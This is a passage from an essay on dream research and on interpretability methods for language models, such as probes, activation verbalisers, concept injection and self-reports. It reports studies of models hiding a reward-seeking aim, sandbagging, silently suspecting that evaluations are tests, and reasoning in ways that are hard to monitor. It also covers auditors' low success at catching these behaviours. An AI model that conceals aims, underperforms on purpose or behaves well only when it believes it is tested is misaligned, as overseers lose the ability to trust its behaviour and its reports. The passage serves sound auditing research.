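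The team's 2017 paper compared EEG recordings from before each kind of answer. According to *Exploring the neural correlates of dream phenomenology and altered states of consciousness*, reports of dreaming in N2 sleep tended to follow a decrease in slow activity and an increase in fast activity towards the back of the brain. Siclari and colleagues also monitored this region's activity during non-REM sleep to predict, before waking people, whether they would report a dream.

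The decrease in slow activity also appeared when people said they had dreamed but could not remember what about. This suggests that the signal depends on having had a dream and not on recalling its content. The result doesn't help with dreams that people forget completely, because researchers who trust the sleeper's answer would count even a correct detection of one as an error.

Ruby (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, disputes the 2017 findings and argues that there is still no reliable physiological sign of dreaming, except in rare cases. Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020), in *The Dream Catcher experiment*, looked for such signs in the strength of different EEG rhythms. Some researchers collected the data, and others analysed it blind and failed to detect dreaming.

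Small studies are one likely reason for such conflicts. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (2025) introduces DREAM, which pools 20 datasets covering 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. It found that EEG features could predict reports of experience in both REM and non-REM sleep. When people reported dreams from non-REM sleep, their brain activity had looked more like wakefulness than deep sleep, according to the Bial Foundation's *What do dreams tell us about the human brain?* (2025). This strengthens the case for a general link between EEG and reported dreaming, but a link found across thousands of awakenings may be too weak to determine whether a particular sleeper is dreaming. The labels also still come from what people say on waking, so forgotten dreams remain a problem.

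### Choosing what people hear before they sleep

Researchers can influence what people dream about, but they can't produce a dream whose content they know in advance. In *Pre-sleep experiences shape neural activity and dream content in the sleeping brain* (2025), participants listened to different audiobooks before falling asleep. EEG activity during REM sleep carried information about which audiobook a person had heard. Raters who had not been told which audiobook it was could also identify it from the dream reports.

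The audiobook gives researchers a fact they can use to check the decoder and the reports separately. They had no such fact in the 2013 experiment. But they know only what the person heard, not what she dreamed. If she remembers the story when she wakes, she could include it in her report even if she didn't dream about it.

The study's other main finding reduces this worry. Participants who reported dreaming about the audiobook also showed stronger traces of it in their brain activity during sleep. We would have less reason to expect this link if people had only added the story to their reports on waking. The link could still arise, though, if the people who found the story most gripping both replayed it more in sleep and thought of it more readily on waking.

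### Answering from inside a dream

Lucid dreamers realise during a dream that they are dreaming. Most muscles are paralysed in REM sleep, but the eyes can still move, so a lucid dreamer can signal by looking left and right in an agreed pattern. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) asked people questions while they slept, which they could answer with such signals. The study involved 36 people at four laboratories in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

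One participant, a 19-year-old American, signalled during an afternoon nap that he was in a lucid dream. The researchers said "8 minus 6", and within three seconds he moved his eyes left and right twice. They asked again and he gave the same answer. Participants had practised the method beforehand but did not know which questions to expect.

Across the four laboratories, the researchers asked 158 questions after a participant had signalled a lucid dream. They received 29 correct answers, from six people, and five incorrect ones. Another 18% of the questions produced signals that the raters could not agree on, and 60% produced no response. As with the vegetative patient's silence, the researchers cannot tell whether those dreamers missed the question or could not reply. So many correct answers are hard to explain as random eye movements. When the researchers tried 379 times to get an answer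 during REM sleep with no sign of lucidity, they received one correct answer and one incorrect one.

Like the patient's answers through the scanner, these signals are reports, and they remove most of the delay between the dream and the report. They also let researchers compare what people remember on waking with a recording of what happened. Some participants forgot the exchange, and others misremembered the question or their answer. A German participant received "4 minus 0" in flashes of Morse code and correctly signalled "4". After waking, he insisted that the question had been "4 plus 0". Since both questions have the same answer, the recording can't show whether he misread the question in the dream or misremembered it later. An answer given at the time can therefore differ from one given afterwards, even when both are sincere. This distinction also matters when researchers question a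 neural network during or after a computation.

Mallett and colleagues mention a later study in which some dreamers answered correctly but remembered nothing on waking. Either they answered automatically, without any experience, or they had an experience and forgot it. If they forgot it, some people who say they weren't dreaming are wrong.

Karen Konkoly, Delphine Oudiette and their team have since asked dreamers about the dream itself. Bial Foundation's *Can we understand, in real time, what is unfolding inside the dreaming* (2026) describes how lucid dreamers learned to signal with set patterns of sniffs whether their eyes were open or closed in the dream and whether they could see anything. The researchers recorded 150 of these signals from 11 people. When awake people close their eyes, a brain rhythm called alpha becomes much stronger. The researchers found no robust increase in alpha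 when dreamers signalled that they had closed their dream eyes.

A decoder trained on waking people to label strong alpha as "eyes closed" would therefore have contradicted these dreamers' reports. The dreamers also signaled that closing their dream eyes made the scene fade only about half the time, and in the three people who reported both seeing and not seeing, alpha was stronger when they saw nothing. Strong alpha may reflect the loss of visual experience, which usually accompanies closed eyes in waking life but often does not in dreams. If so, the dreamers were correct and the decoder's label would have been wrong, though three people is a very small sample.

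### How far this answers Dennett

Dennett's theory could explain a lucid dreamer's story on waking, since the brain might compose a dream about knowing that one is dreaming. It is much harder for the theory to explain a correct answer to a new question during REM sleep. If the theory were right, the unconscious process that composes dreams would have to understand the question, do the subtraction, remember the code from before sleep and reply. It is much more likely that the dreamer was conscious, as with the patient who followed instructions in the scanner. Rosen considers eye signals the strongest evidence that people have experiences in their sleep.

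The evidence covers only lucid dreamers, and only the moments when they are signalling. A sceptic can accept that lucid dreamers are conscious but deny that ordinary dreamers are, especially since one study suggests that lucid dreaming is a mixture of REM sleep and waking. Independent experts unanimously scored 26 of the 29 correct answers as occurring in REM sleep, but the standard scoring criteria may not distinguish such a mixture from REM sleep. Windt replies that the sceptic's position looks increasingly contrived, because it requires two very different explanations for dreams that people describe in similar ways. Her reply seems right, though it depends on the similarity of the reports.

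A more direct test might use people who become lucid partway through an ordinary dream. While still asleep, they could immediately signal whether they had been indoors or outdoors a few seconds earlier, and researchers could compare the answer with a decoder's output for those seconds. On the cassette theory, memories of a dream arrive on waking, so a dreamer who is still asleep should have nothing to report.

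## What decoders find in language models and what the models say

Researchers can run a neural network on the same input as often as they like, whereas nobody can replay a dream. They can record every activation, change one during a run, and see whether the output changes. But they still need decoders to work out what the activations mean, and a decoder's output can conflict with what the model writes about itself.

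### Probes and what the network uses

The simplest decoder for a network is a probe, usually a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats probes as the counterpart of neuroscientists' decoding models, and the case against the decoder's dictum applies to probes too. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that decoding information from a language model does not show that the model uses it, and that some very accurate probes only exploit the format of a task.

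Testing whether a system uses the information a decoder finds is much easier in a network than in a brain. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count up to ten black shapes, which it eventually did without error. The network divides a picture into patches and computes an activation for each patch at each of its 12 layers. It also computes a summary activation for the whole picture, which supplies the answer. To test one patch, they ran the network on a picture with two shapes, then on the same picture with one shape removed. They copied the patch's activation from the first run into the second and checked whether the answer changed from one to two.

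In the last layers, a probe could read the total count more than 90% of the time from the activation of a patch containing a shape, but copying that activation did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate, but copying the activation changed the answer, even when the patch contained the shape that was in both pictures. Similarly, a probe could read the count from the summary activation by the middle layers, but replacing that activation changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the count moves from the patches to the summary in the middle layers. After that, the patches still contain the count, but the model no longer uses it there.

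*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. Probes could distinguish spatial problems from logical ones at every layer, but interventions worked only in a limited region. Sometimes a model does use the probed information to produce its answer. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied a model that could count black stones perfectly. The paper tested whether hiding one to five stones from the model's later computation lowered its answer by the same number, and concludes that the model used the features the probes had found to count.

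*RepProbe* (2026) describes a conflict between a probe and a model's answer. The model had to count the repetitions of an action in a video. A linear probe, trained on 1,000 labelled clips, read the count from the final layer more accurately than the model stated it. The model also computes its answer from that activation by a linear step, so the count was there in a form it could have used. This resembles blindsight, in that the system has information that does not reach its answer. The comparison slightly favours the probe, which had to choose among only 20 counts and had no other task to learn. Still, the researchers know how often the action occurred, so they can tell whether the probe or the model was right.

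### A wrong account of an addition

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* in its Transformer Circuits Thread. Among other cases, the paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

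The model's explanation was wrong in much the same way as the explanations Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave. It matched what an outsider would have guessed, and the model's training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1. By Nisbett and Wilson's test, the model's answer is no evidence that it had any access to its own computation.

Like the shoppers, the model is wrong about a process, but it might still be right about which number it was about to write. A person who has practised addition for years might also say she carried a digit when she had remembered the answer.

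### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can find only what it was trained to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that produces open-ended descriptions instead. The method starts with three copies of a language model. The target stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The verbaliser is trained to turn a single activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The reconstructor must reconstruct the original activation from this text alone.

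Researchers usually don't know what an activation means, so they have no correct description to train the verbaliser on. They score the round trip instead. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the verbaliser's text and AR(*z*) the activation that the reconstructor produces from it, the loss is the average squared distance between the two activations:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance directly. The verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. It generates several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

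Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from guessing the average activation every time. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give 3, the fraction is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Their finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training avoids the usual problem with labels because it takes nothing from the stimulus, an instruction or the model's own reports. It still carries some human and machine assumptions. The verbaliser produced nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first asked another Claude model to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" as it read a passage, then trained the verbaliser on the resulting summaries. That step alone brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, but the researchers acknowledge that it also introduced unknown biases.

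The loss also doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code in which, say, the order of the paragraphs carries information. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

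### Checking the descriptions

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. The researchers edited that text to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two activations to the model's own. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time.

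This might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids that problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions included a note indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description and again added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not ask for them. This is good evidence that the description had captured something that affected the choice. The behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

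The verbaliser's descriptions also contain made-up details. Its description of the couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the input. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. Further training did not make false claims noticeably rarer.

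Researchers could identify these errors by checking the descriptions against the input text. They can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and those claims may have a different error rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other methods.

In one case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and was relying on that. They also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model answered. A separate method for tracing which features influence an output confirmed that the model had computed the answer in advance. The researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone, though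 someone who had read only the word "deception" could easily have reached a harsher conclusion.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Companies test how a model behaves in invented scenarios before they release it. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model reads that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. If the model recognises the scenario as a test, its good behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do in a real case.

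Claude models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 also represented this suspicion without writing about it. In one blackmail transcript with no such remark, the verbaliser's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how common this was, they had the verbaliser describe the activations at 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from each of the model's responses. They counted a response as showing awareness of a test if a grading program judged that any of its 50 descriptions referred to one.

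By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a decoded rate of 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, where it never mentioned suspecting a test, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The rate was under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

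Counting a response as aware if any of 50 descriptions qualifies makes false alarms more likely, as repeated testing did with unresponsive patients. If each description had a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of responses would wrongly count as aware. The low rate in ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are much rarer than that there, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

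Among the comparison cases, the method wrongly flagged 2 of 50 programming sessions by Anthropic's own staff. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the verbaliser had presumably detected the topic of testing rather than a belief that the conversation was itself a test. Similarly, the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, though a model could recognise the format of a well-known set of problems without concluding anything about its own situation.

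### A belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they can't check these results against the model's actual belief, because it is unobservable. Instead, they made three kinds of change that should raise or lower the belief, and tested whether the decoded rate moved in the same direction.

The decoded rate differed as expected between evaluations and real use. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, again as expected, although several differences were small enough to be chance. They also obtained a vector by comparing the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested with those on a similar prompt that did not. Adding this vector to the model's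 activations raised the decoded rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

These results fit the claim that the verbaliser detects a belief, but they also fit a weaker one. Real conversations and realistic prompts contain fewer signs of a test, so a verbaliser that only described how test-like the text looked would have passed both of those checks. Adding the vector avoided this problem by leaving the text unchanged, but it put the idea of testing into the activations that the verbaliser reads. A more demanding check would be whether the decoded awareness predicts the model's behaviour across repeated runs of the same prompt.

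The researchers claim only that the decoded rate moves in the same direction as the belief. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. In the blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed. Sampling only fifty tokens from a response several thousand tokens long may explain some of the gap, but the verbaliser also found nothing at tokens right next to the model's written suspicion. Because the decoder can miss suspicion that the model reports, a low decoded rate is weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

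A model that writes nothing about a test hasn't denied suspecting one, because nobody has asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise two objections to asking afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The question would give the model a chance to put together clues it had not considered while responding, and a deceptive model might lie. The first problem resembles the one with dream reports, since an answer given later comes from a different state.

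### A model with a known hidden aim

When researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, they have something close to ground truth about that aim. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The training material included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why.

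Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an automated auditor, another Claude model with research tools. The auditor succeeded if it established that the target knew it was exploiting the flaws of reward models. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a verbaliser and no access to the training data, and in under 3% with other tools for reading activations but no verbaliser.

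That is a real improvement, but the method still failed at least 85% of the time on a model known to have a hidden aim. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that another model has a hidden aim, and her method detects such aims 15% of the time with no false alarms. If one audit finds nothing, the chance is still 46%.

The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalisers trained on a later layer often named individual biases but not the aim that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

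### Whether a verbaliser is a decoder or a reporter

A verbaliser is a decoder in the sense that researchers trained it to describe another system's activations, and the target model itself gives no answers. But the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target and writes in sentences, so its output reads like a report from the target. No brain decoder has started with all of its subject's knowledge, as a verbaliser does.

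*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier verbalisers told researchers anything they could not learn from the input text. In one task, a verbaliser had to use a model's activations to state facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. With one model, Llama 3.1, a trained verbaliser was right 64% of the time on average. The same model also scored 64% when it received only the text and the question. A high score on this task is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser has read anything beyond the input.

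They then trained a target model on biographies of invented people. When the invented details matched the stereotypes a person's name suggests, the verbaliser identified the person's country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the names, this fell to 3%. With invented names and invented details, accuracy was zero for every attribute, although the target had learned the facts. The verbaliser may have failed here because the researchers read only the earlier layers and the target retrieves such facts later.

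The reverse experiment is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target, so a faithful description of the target's activations would have contained none of them. The trained verbaliser gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but Li and colleagues conclude that the verbaliser was supplying its own knowledge. The language models in brain decoders do something similar when they replace an improbable word with a probable one.

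Li and colleagues used fairly small models and did not test natural language autoencoders. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model given the full text would probably also do well on all five of their accuracy tests. Their editing experiments are less open to this objection, because the edits changed the target's behaviour.

In the audit, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so it had implicit knowledge of the fictional Oxford study. It might have decoded chocolate from an activation and added the study from its own memory. This would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether the target was representing reward models at that moment, but it hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the target has learned, because the verbaliser learned it from the same training.

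### Training a model to report on itself

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of a model, each with one known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made each version describe its own behaviour in the first person when asked. Researchers can attach the same adapter to a new version whose behaviour they don't know.

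On a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess, an auditor with the adapter found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on a copy of the reward-exploiting model built from Llama 3.3. With the adapter, this model admitted 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without it, but it never stated the aim behind them. The verbaliser had the opposite strength in its own audit, where it helped to find the aim but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. (The underlying models were different, so this isn't a strict comparison.)

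The adapter also tends to report the behaviours it was trained on even in models that lack them. Shenoy and colleagues looked for sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability. In two models that were sandbagging, 33% of responses reported sandbagging or something similar, compared with 15.8% in similar models that were not.

One reason to call the adapter's output a self-report is that, in a smaller model, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. This suggests that the model already had the information and needed little help to express it. But Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense of access to facts that the training data alone would not reveal. Researchers also trained the adapter as they would a decoder, by rewarding it for matching their labels. The first-person wording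 is therefore no reason to trust the adapter's output more than a decoder's. As with a decoder, the adapter's accuracy is known only for the kinds of model on which someone has measured it.

A verbaliser is better regarded as another decoder, but not an independent one. The arithmetic for combining a decoder with a report assumed that their errors were unrelated. A verbaliser that shares the target model's knowledge may also share its mistakes, so its agreement with the model's report is weaker evidence than a simple probe's agreement would be.

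### Asking a model for a number

Psychologists often ask people to rate their mood on a scale, and Martorell (2026) asked a language model to do the same. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, he generated 40 ten-turn conversations with a small Llama model and, after each turn, asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. He compared the ratings with the readings of probes trained to distinguish, for example, happy responses from sad ones. The probes measure a direction in the model's activations, and Martorell takes no position on whether the model feels anything.

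The model tended to give the same one or two numbers every time, so Martorell calculated an average rating from the probabilities the model assigned to all ten digits. If it gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the rating would be 7.4. In the original version of the paper, these ratings followed the probes fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.76. Adding the "happy" direction to the activations also raised the happiness rating. Martorell concluded that small models could track their own emotive states.

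A later revision of the paper reached a much less favourable conclusion. It covered eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, and compared the probe's readings before and after the rating question. The question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Among the combinations of model and concept with a significant link, the reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and the reading after it explained 13.6%. Adding a direction still changed the ratings, so they depended on the activations, but mostly on activations that the question had already altered.

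The ratings were not very specific either. For instance, a model's rating of its own happiness was often more closely related to the probe for another concept than to the probe for happiness. Its self-ratings were also related almost as closely to its ratings of the user as to its ratings of "the assistant", which is arguably the same subject as the model. Larger models distinguished better between themselves and the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the probed state.

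The apparent shift may be partly due to the probe. After the question, the probe reads activations that the model is using to produce a number, so it may be detecting the rating instead of the state. Even so, this wouldn't make the ratings a good measure of the earlier state. The revised paper recommends using a self-report only once researchers have shown that it tracks the state before the question. This is easier to test in a network than in a person, because researchers can run the same conversation with and without the question.

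### Reported and actual risk-taking

Some self-reports describe how the model tends to behave, so researchers can check them against its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether the same internal change would affect both a model's reports about its risk-taking and how many risks it takes. They gave four open models two questionnaires designed for people and two gambling tasks. In one task, the model chose how far to inflate a balloon that earned more as it grew but might burst.

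Researchers built vectors from several sources and added each one to the models' activations during both questionnaires and gambling tasks. Vectors from descriptions of a risk-loving personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but did not clearly change the gambling in any of 40 comparable combinations. Vectors from the models' own choices in the tasks changed the gambling in all 16 combinations but had only a weak effect on the questionnaire answers.

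Vectors from direct instructions, such as "Take maximum risks", seemed to affect both reports and behaviour. But only 32% of their effect on gambling remained after the researchers removed cues that had little to do with risk, such as a general push towards larger quantities. The directions that moved the reports were otherwise nearly perpendicular to those that moved the behaviour, so removing one kind hardly weakened the other. When the researchers combined one of each with opposite signs, 69% to 89% of the combinations made a model report caution while it gambled more, or the reverse.

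These interventions show that a model's report can differ from its behaviour, but they don't show that the two usually differ in an unaltered model. They still count against using a questionnaire as an easy substitute for observing behaviour. In the phobia trial, it was reasonable to believe the patients' ratings because fear is a feeling. An auditor who wants to know whether a model will take risks has no similar reason to prefer its report.

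Written output may become less informative for companies that monitor their models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months over its older goal of fully explaining how networks work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

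## Planting a known state in a network and asking about it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check whether a model really suspected it was being tested, because nobody had planted the suspicion. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating an internal state and then asking about it. Neurosurgeons did something similar with people before anyone tried it on a language model.

### Stimulating the brain during surgery

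Surgeons sometimes keep a patient awake during a brain operation to apply a weak current to an area and ask what she notices. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated seven such patients. Current in the right inferior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, gave them a strong desire to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. When the researchers increased the current in parietal areas, patients believed they had actually moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. Current in the premotor region, further forward, made patients' mouths and limbs move, but Desmurget and colleagues report that the patients firmly denied having moved.

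The muscle recordings show that both kinds of report were false. The stimulation provides evidence about what causes such reports. A researcher who only observed the parietal cortex might find that its activity rises when people say they have moved, but she could not tell whether the activity causes the report or a real movement causes both. A surgeon controls when the current is on, so if patients report moving only when it is on, the report depends on the current.

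Stimulation gives the surgeon only partial ground truth. When a patient says she wants to move her hand, the surgeon knows where the current went but has only her report as evidence that it produced a desire.

*Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* raises the further concern that a nearby tumour may have reorganised the cortex of one of Desmurget's patients. A later study, *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, used a better control. Patients moved a hand and described how they were doing while surgeons stimulated either the premotor cortex or an area that processes touch. Both kinds of stimulation stopped the hand, but only premotor stimulation left patients unaware that it had stopped, so the interruption alone can't explain why they didn't notice.

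### Concept injection

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted states in Anthropic's Claude models. He first made a vector, a list of numbers, to represent a known concept such as bread. He asked a model to talk about bread, recorded its activation at one layer just before it replied, and subtracted the average activation for the same request with 100 other words in place of "bread". This removes whatever the requests have in common, so the remainder should be specific to bread. If an activation had only two numbers, (5, 2) for bread and (3, 2) on average, the vector would be (2, 0).

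Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of the answer. The prompt was the same on every trial, so the model could not get the answer from it.

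Another model graded the responses. To pass, a response had to be coherent and claim to detect a thought before naming the right concept. Without the requirement about order, a model could pass by writing "bread" for no apparent reason and then inferring from its own text that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released models reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, which is still far too low to explain the successes. The misses matter more to anyone relying on the reports, because they mean that the absence of a report is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. The same was true of the patients who failed the command-following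 tests, whose failures were weak evidence too.

Lindsey checked whether injection simply made the model say "yes" more often. He injected the same vectors while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also tried random vectors, which had to be larger to have any effect. At that size, they led the model to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it named had no discernible connection to anything.

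He describes the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context. The experiment can verify that the model detected something and named the right concept, but not the details the model often adds, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". His vectors may also carry meanings besides the intended one. He draws no conclusion about whether the models are conscious.

Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the reply himself. When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called it an accident. Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant to, and sometimes invented a reason, if he had injected the vector for "bread" while it was reading the sentence. Injecting the vector after the reply had no similar effect, so the answer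 must have depended on the earlier activations. But the model's claim that it had meant to say the word was still false, because it had not chosen the word.

### Whether "yes" means that the model detected something

Counting "yes" answers, as Lindsey did in his control, can miss a general push towards "yes". A language model scores every possible next word, and the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" determines the odds between them. Suppose an injection raises the score for "yes" by 3 relative to "no" on every question. If the gap for "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −10, the chance of "yes" rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 1,100, which nobody would notice in a few hundred trials. If the gap for the detection question starts at −2, the chance rises from 12% to 73%.

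*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post, therefore compares the scores themselves in 14 open models. On average, injection shifted scores towards "yes" no more on the detection question than on factual questions. But results varied widely between models. The shift on the detection question was much larger than on the factual ones in one small Qwen model and much smaller in a larger one, so the average is poor evidence that no model detects anything.

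The post's mismatch test is more informative. Each model was injected with the vector for one concept, such as oceans, or for a very different one, such as masquerades, and was then asked whether it detected an injected thought about the first concept. None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the question.

The post suggests that injection makes a model less certain of the answer it would otherwise give, so a confident "no" becomes less confident and sometimes changes to "yes". If so, injection should also weaken a confident "yes" to questions such as "Is the Earth round?", and it did in several models, though not in all. After the model says "yes", the vector is still active and makes its own concept the likely next word. On this account, the model can name the right concept without having identified it.

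### Detecting that something is wrong but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also separate detecting an injection from identifying it, but they think the detection is real. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 54% of its coherent responses and Llama in 32%. Neither model did so in trials without an injection, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Even at its best layer for identification, Qwen named the right concept only 14% of the time, and Llama 13%.

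"Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one. This suggests that the models had little information about the content, since a model with even a rough indication that the thought concerned the sea might guess "water". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it almost as often, but mentioned the right concept much less for injections at later layers. This fits the idea that the vector supplies the concept's name while the model is writing its answer.

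Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that models with injected thoughts readily affirm strange claims. At many layers, the models reported a thought injected into another model about as often as one injected into themselves. Even at a setting chosen because this did not happen, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time and affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported a thought injected into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the detection seems real, but the raw detection rate overstates it.

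In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that models detect injections directly instead of inferring them, because at some layers the models rarely reported injected thoughts when asked about another model. Lederman and Mahowald lost confidence in this argument when they found that the prompt about the other model was much longer. A similarly long prompt about the model itself also produced few reports.

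They compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people really do sense that something has happened but invent a story about what it was. The blindsight patient GY may be a closer parallel, since he sometimes seems to know that a stimulus has appeared without knowing what it is.

### Tampering or strange text

A model may detect something unusual without being able to distinguish a change in its activations from odd text in its prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they left the activations alone but put odd statements in the prompt, such as a claim that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only choices were "injected" and "not injected", Llama 3.1 70B often classified these trials as "injected".

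The researchers then gave the models a third choice, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and tended to answer "injected". Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and Qwen 2.5 72B rarely reported either kind of interference. None of the three could reliably distinguish tampering with its activations from strange text.

This is a serious problem for the claim that models recognise their internal states as internal. The failure is less surprising given that the results Singh and colleagues report for this test come from injecting the vector at layer 2, where a change to the activations may be hard to tell from a change to the words. But they also searched later layers and reported the settings at which the models were most accurate.

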